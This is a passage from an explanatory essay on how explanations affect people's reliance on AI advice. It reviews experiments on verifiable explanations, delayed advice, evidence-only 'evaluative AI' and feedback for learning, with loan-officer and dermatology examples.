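Too little trust is also harmful, because it leads people to ignore good advice. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) questions the common assumption that people come to trust a system by understanding it. It argues that people may also need trust because explanation is difficult. For example, a loan officer who uses a neural network cannot follow every calculation, so he has to accept some of what it does without an explanation.

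People may not need explanations to form this initial trust. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites research in which people tended to trust algorithms' recommendations without being told how the algorithms worked. It also cites studies in which plausible advice led people to trust wrong information, especially when they knew little about the subject.

But people also reject good advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews, participants who had answered wrongly usually rejected the AI's right answer, with or without an explanation. Half of the advice was wrong, so some caution was sensible, but participants would have done better if they had accepted more of the correct advice.

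Raising everyone's trust would be a crude solution, because an explanation that persuades a sceptical officer to accept good advice may also persuade a trusting colleague to stop checking. Koch describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who trusted generative AI more reported putting less effort into critical thinking.

People may under-rely on an AI system because they overestimate their own competence rather than because of the system itself. According to Koch, an experiment by He and colleagues with 249 people found that those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. Ma and colleagues found that people relied on AI more sensibly when their self-confidence was more accurate. An officer who ignores good recommendations might therefore learn more from a list of his own past mistakes than from a better explanation of the system.

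## Changing the design so that people check the advice

If people believe an explanation but don't make better decisions with it, a designer can change what the explanation contains, when it appears, or whether the system recommends anything at all. Each change is meant to get people to check the advice, and most require more time or effort from them.

### Making checking cheaper than doing the task

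Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit of being right. If a task takes someone ten minutes on her own, she has a good reason to check the AI's explanation when checking takes 30 seconds. When it takes nine minutes, checking saves her almost no time over doing the task herself, and she can accept the advice in a second. On this account, many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them was about as much work as the task.

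In one experiment, participants had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the path to the suggested exit highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path did not reduce over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, where finding the way unaided is slow, it reduced over-reliance, and people also chose the right exit more often. In a second experiment, some people got the same path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace for themselves. These people over-relied more than people with the highlighted path, and about as much as people with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing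 a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

These conditions were favourable because every wrong suggestion came with an explanation that exposed the mistake. But a language model can write a rationale with no visible fault for a wrong diagnosis.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to verify that Einstein was born in Ulm, but highlighted praise in a film review is not enough to verify that the critic liked the film, because the rest of the review may be scathing. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider verification more important than faithfulness to how the AI reached its answer.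 A highlighted path out of a maze is correct even if the AI found the exit in some other way.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification. In the five where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence also managed it. Fok and Weld made these judgements themselves, after the results were published, and one now looks doubtful. They class written rationales for LSAT questions as unverifiable, yet in Cohen and colleagues' small experiment, people who read a newer model's rationales were much more accurate than the AI. How easily people can verify an answer may depend on the quality of the rationale as well as on the task.

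If people could verify every answer perfectly, and solved the remaining cases as well as they usually do, then

accuracy together = AI's accuracy + (1 − AI's accuracy) × person's accuracy alone

In an example from Fok and Weld, a person who is right 80 percent of the time works with an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. If the AI's mistakes are obvious, the person can accept its correct answers and answer the remaining questions alone. Together they are right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent of the time, slightly more often than the person working without the AI.

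A loan officer cannot verify in advance that an applicant will default, because one of two borrowers with identical applications may repay while the other does not. If the AI's explanation cites three missed payments, he can check whether the applicant missed them. But if they turn out to be somebody else's, refusing the loan could still be right for another reason, so he has to assess the application from the beginning.

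### Putting the evidence on the screen

A program can also show the documents behind its answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, including the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants could open two documents in the same window, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group read a written explanation of the verdict, another read a written explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

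Only three people opened no documents. In earlier studies, which linked to outside web pages, people clicked the links only 10 to 28 percent of the time. Having the text one click away, beside the claim, probably led more people to open it.

Written explanations reduced this checking. Of the people who got no explanation, 83 percent opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the groups that got one. A summary is quicker to read than the documents, but it comes from the same system that people need to check.

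People used 73 percent of the AI's correct verdicts and 36 percent of its wrong ones, with no significant difference between the groups. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence let people evaluate the AI successfully. But everyone had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much worse people would have done without it.

Evidence takes time to read and can mislead. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. A system could also select only the documents that support its verdict. In early trials, when the researchers asked people whether the claim was true and set no time limit, they often read the documents and ignored the AI. They might decide well that way, but there is then little reason to have the AI.

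### Asking for an answer first, or delaying the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before they saw the advice. They borrowed the idea from medicine, which uses checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both, and was right about the ingredient 75 percent of the time.

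Some people saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others saw them only after waiting 30 seconds, clicking a button, or giving their own answer, which they could then change. The results for these three designs did not differ significantly, so the researchers pooled them.

When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient it recommended in 64 percent of answers if the advice appeared immediately, and in 48 percent under the three designs. Correct answers rose from 8 to 27 percent. People without AI got 49 percent of the same meals right, so the designs removed less than half of the harm from the wrong advice.

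Over all the meals, the three designs made no significant difference to accuracy. People identified the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with them and 56 percent when the advice appeared at once. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 67 percent of the time under the three designs and 72 percent without them, so the loss from ignoring good advice roughly offset the gain from resisting bad advice.

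Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. The table shows projected results for other levels of AI accuracy, assuming people would behave the same way.

| How often the AI is right | Advice at once | Answer first, delay or on request | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 47% | 44% |
| 75% (as in the experiment) | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| 90% | 66% | 63% | 41% |

The figures are rough, and people would probably notice if an AI were wrong half the time. But the figures suggest that these designs are most useful with a mediocre AI and may slightly reduce accuracy with a very good one.

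The researchers also measured "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys mental effort, and report that people who scored high gained more on the complete answer, which includes the substitute. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct complete answers rose from 2 to 11 percent among high scorers, while the rise from 3 to 6 percent among low scorers was not significant. For the ingredient alone, both groups gained about equally.

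People rated the system as more complex under the three designs. They also trusted and liked it slightly less, but neither difference was significant. Across all the AI designs, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

### Giving evidence without a recommendation

An AI that waits 30 seconds still recommends an answer and then gives an explanation supporting it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which need not recommend anything. The user picks a possible answer, and the program gives the evidence for and against it.

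His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three reasonably likely diagnoses out of seven possible ones. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's colour, its scarring, its position on the back and its occasional bleeding support that diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, its itchiness and a recent change of colour count against it. She can then select melanoma and see the evidence for and against that.

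Miller bases this partly on how good decision-makers work. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best trainees quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it. An explanation that only supports a recommendation does not help people do that.

He accepts that the approach takes more mental effort and that people may ignore the evidence, as they often ignore explanations. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where someone is accountable for the result and has time to explore the options.

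Tests so far have had mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a system that uses the weight of evidence to list what supports and what contradicts each answer. People made more accurate decisions with it than with recommendations or with explanations alone. They also relied on the AI less, although they rejected slightly more good advice than people who received recommendations. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions. Its participants saw evidence only if they asked for it, and they made limited use of it.

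*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a similar tool that uses a photograph to show evidence for and against skin cancer diagnoses. A doctor may count two signs that usually occur together as separate evidence, as with the loan officer's overlapping reasons.

### Showing only the disagreement

A program that is given the user's reasons can explain only where its own differ. If a loan officer approves an application because of the applicant's income, and the system also counted her income in her favour but refused her for missed payments, the explanation needs to mention only the missed payments. This keeps it short and directs him to the one thing he should check.

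Little direct evidence supports this design, although Koch also thinks such explanations help. Warren and colleagues cite a paper whose title gives its finding, "Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills" (Buçinca and others, 2025).

The user has to enter his reasons, or the program has to guess them. The program may guess wrongly and leave out what he did not know. The design also does not protect the user when he and the AI make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to display.

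### Teaching people to decide without the AI

People who learn from explanations might keep making better decisions after they stop using the AI. To learn this way, they need to find out whether they were right, but few experiments include this feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' review. Participants saw the correct answers as they went along in only ten of them. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases and no practice.

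They measured by how much people and AI together beat the better of the two alone, as a standardised mean difference:

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from the results how reliable the AI is.

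None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so some other feature of the studies that gave feedback could explain the difference. Even when Marusich and colleagues told people after every decision whether they had been right, rationales did not make them more accurate.

The participants in this analysis had the AI's help when researchers measured their performance, so the results do not show that any gain would last without it. To test that, researchers would have to give people new cases without the AI. They would also need a comparison group that had practised with the correct answers but no explanations, since practice alone may teach just as much.

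### A clinician checking a diagnosis

The dermatologist whose patient has a mole on her calf could use several of these designs together. He examines the mole and enters "harmless, even colour" before the program displays anything. The program then estimates a 22 percent probability of melanoma and lists the main reasons missing from his note: the uneven lower border and the growth since April. It shows the photographs from April and today beside these reasons, at the same scale.

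He can compare two photographs in a few seconds, but finding the old one in the record might take minutes. Suppose he sees that the mole has not grown and that someone entered the wrong measurement. Without the growth, the estimate is still 16 percent, above the clinic's limit of 10, so he has to look at the border as well. If he is still unsure, he can ask for the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Only the laboratory can confirm whether the mole is melanoma. When the result arrives, the program shows it alongside his first answer and its own estimate, so he can learn from the case. He will learn less about the moles he leaves alone, because nobody sends those to a laboratory.

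None of the experiments tested this combination, and it would not suit every clinic. A doctor with one minute for each patient would lose half of it to a 30-second delay. He would do better with the estimate, the pair of photographs and some knowledge of how the program tends to fail. For example, if it rarely raises false alarms but sometimes misses a melanoma, he can accept its warnings and use the time to check the moles it rates as harmless.

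If the program is often wrong, the clinician should give his own answer before seeing its output, which should be evidence instead of a recommendation. The clinic should also compare his results with and without the program, because he will do better without it if its error rate is high enough.

Sometimes he cannot check anything, perhaps because there is no earlier photograph and the program's reason is a pattern he has never learned to recognise. A more detailed explanation would not help him then. He needs to know how often the program has been right about similar patients, and a way to find out more, such as a laboratory test or a colleague who knows the pattern.

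### When to leave the explanation out

When readers cannot check an explanation, it mostly leads them to believe the advice, whether or not the advice is right. In Xu and colleagues' study, written rationales helped lay users overall but made wrong advice more harmful. If wrong advice is common or especially harmful, a calibrated probability is the safer choice. A program's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the predictions to which it assigns an 80 percent probability turn out to be right.

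Calibration matters because people respond to the number whether or not it is accurate. In the fact-checking experiment, people used 63 percent of the high-certainty verdicts and 47 percent of the low-certainty ones, even though the researchers had chosen the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were no more likely to be right.

When a document contains the answer, showing the source is better than giving an explanation. If a doctor asks for the maximum dose of a drug, she can quickly check the answer against the relevant line of the official guidance, while a paragraph of reasoning gives her more to read without helping her check it. An explanation also adds little if the task is easy enough for her to do just as quickly herself, or if the AI is so much more accurate than she is that she should always follow it.

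These are reasons not to show the explanation to the person making the decision. The refused applicant may still need one, because she can't contest missed payments that nobody has told her about.
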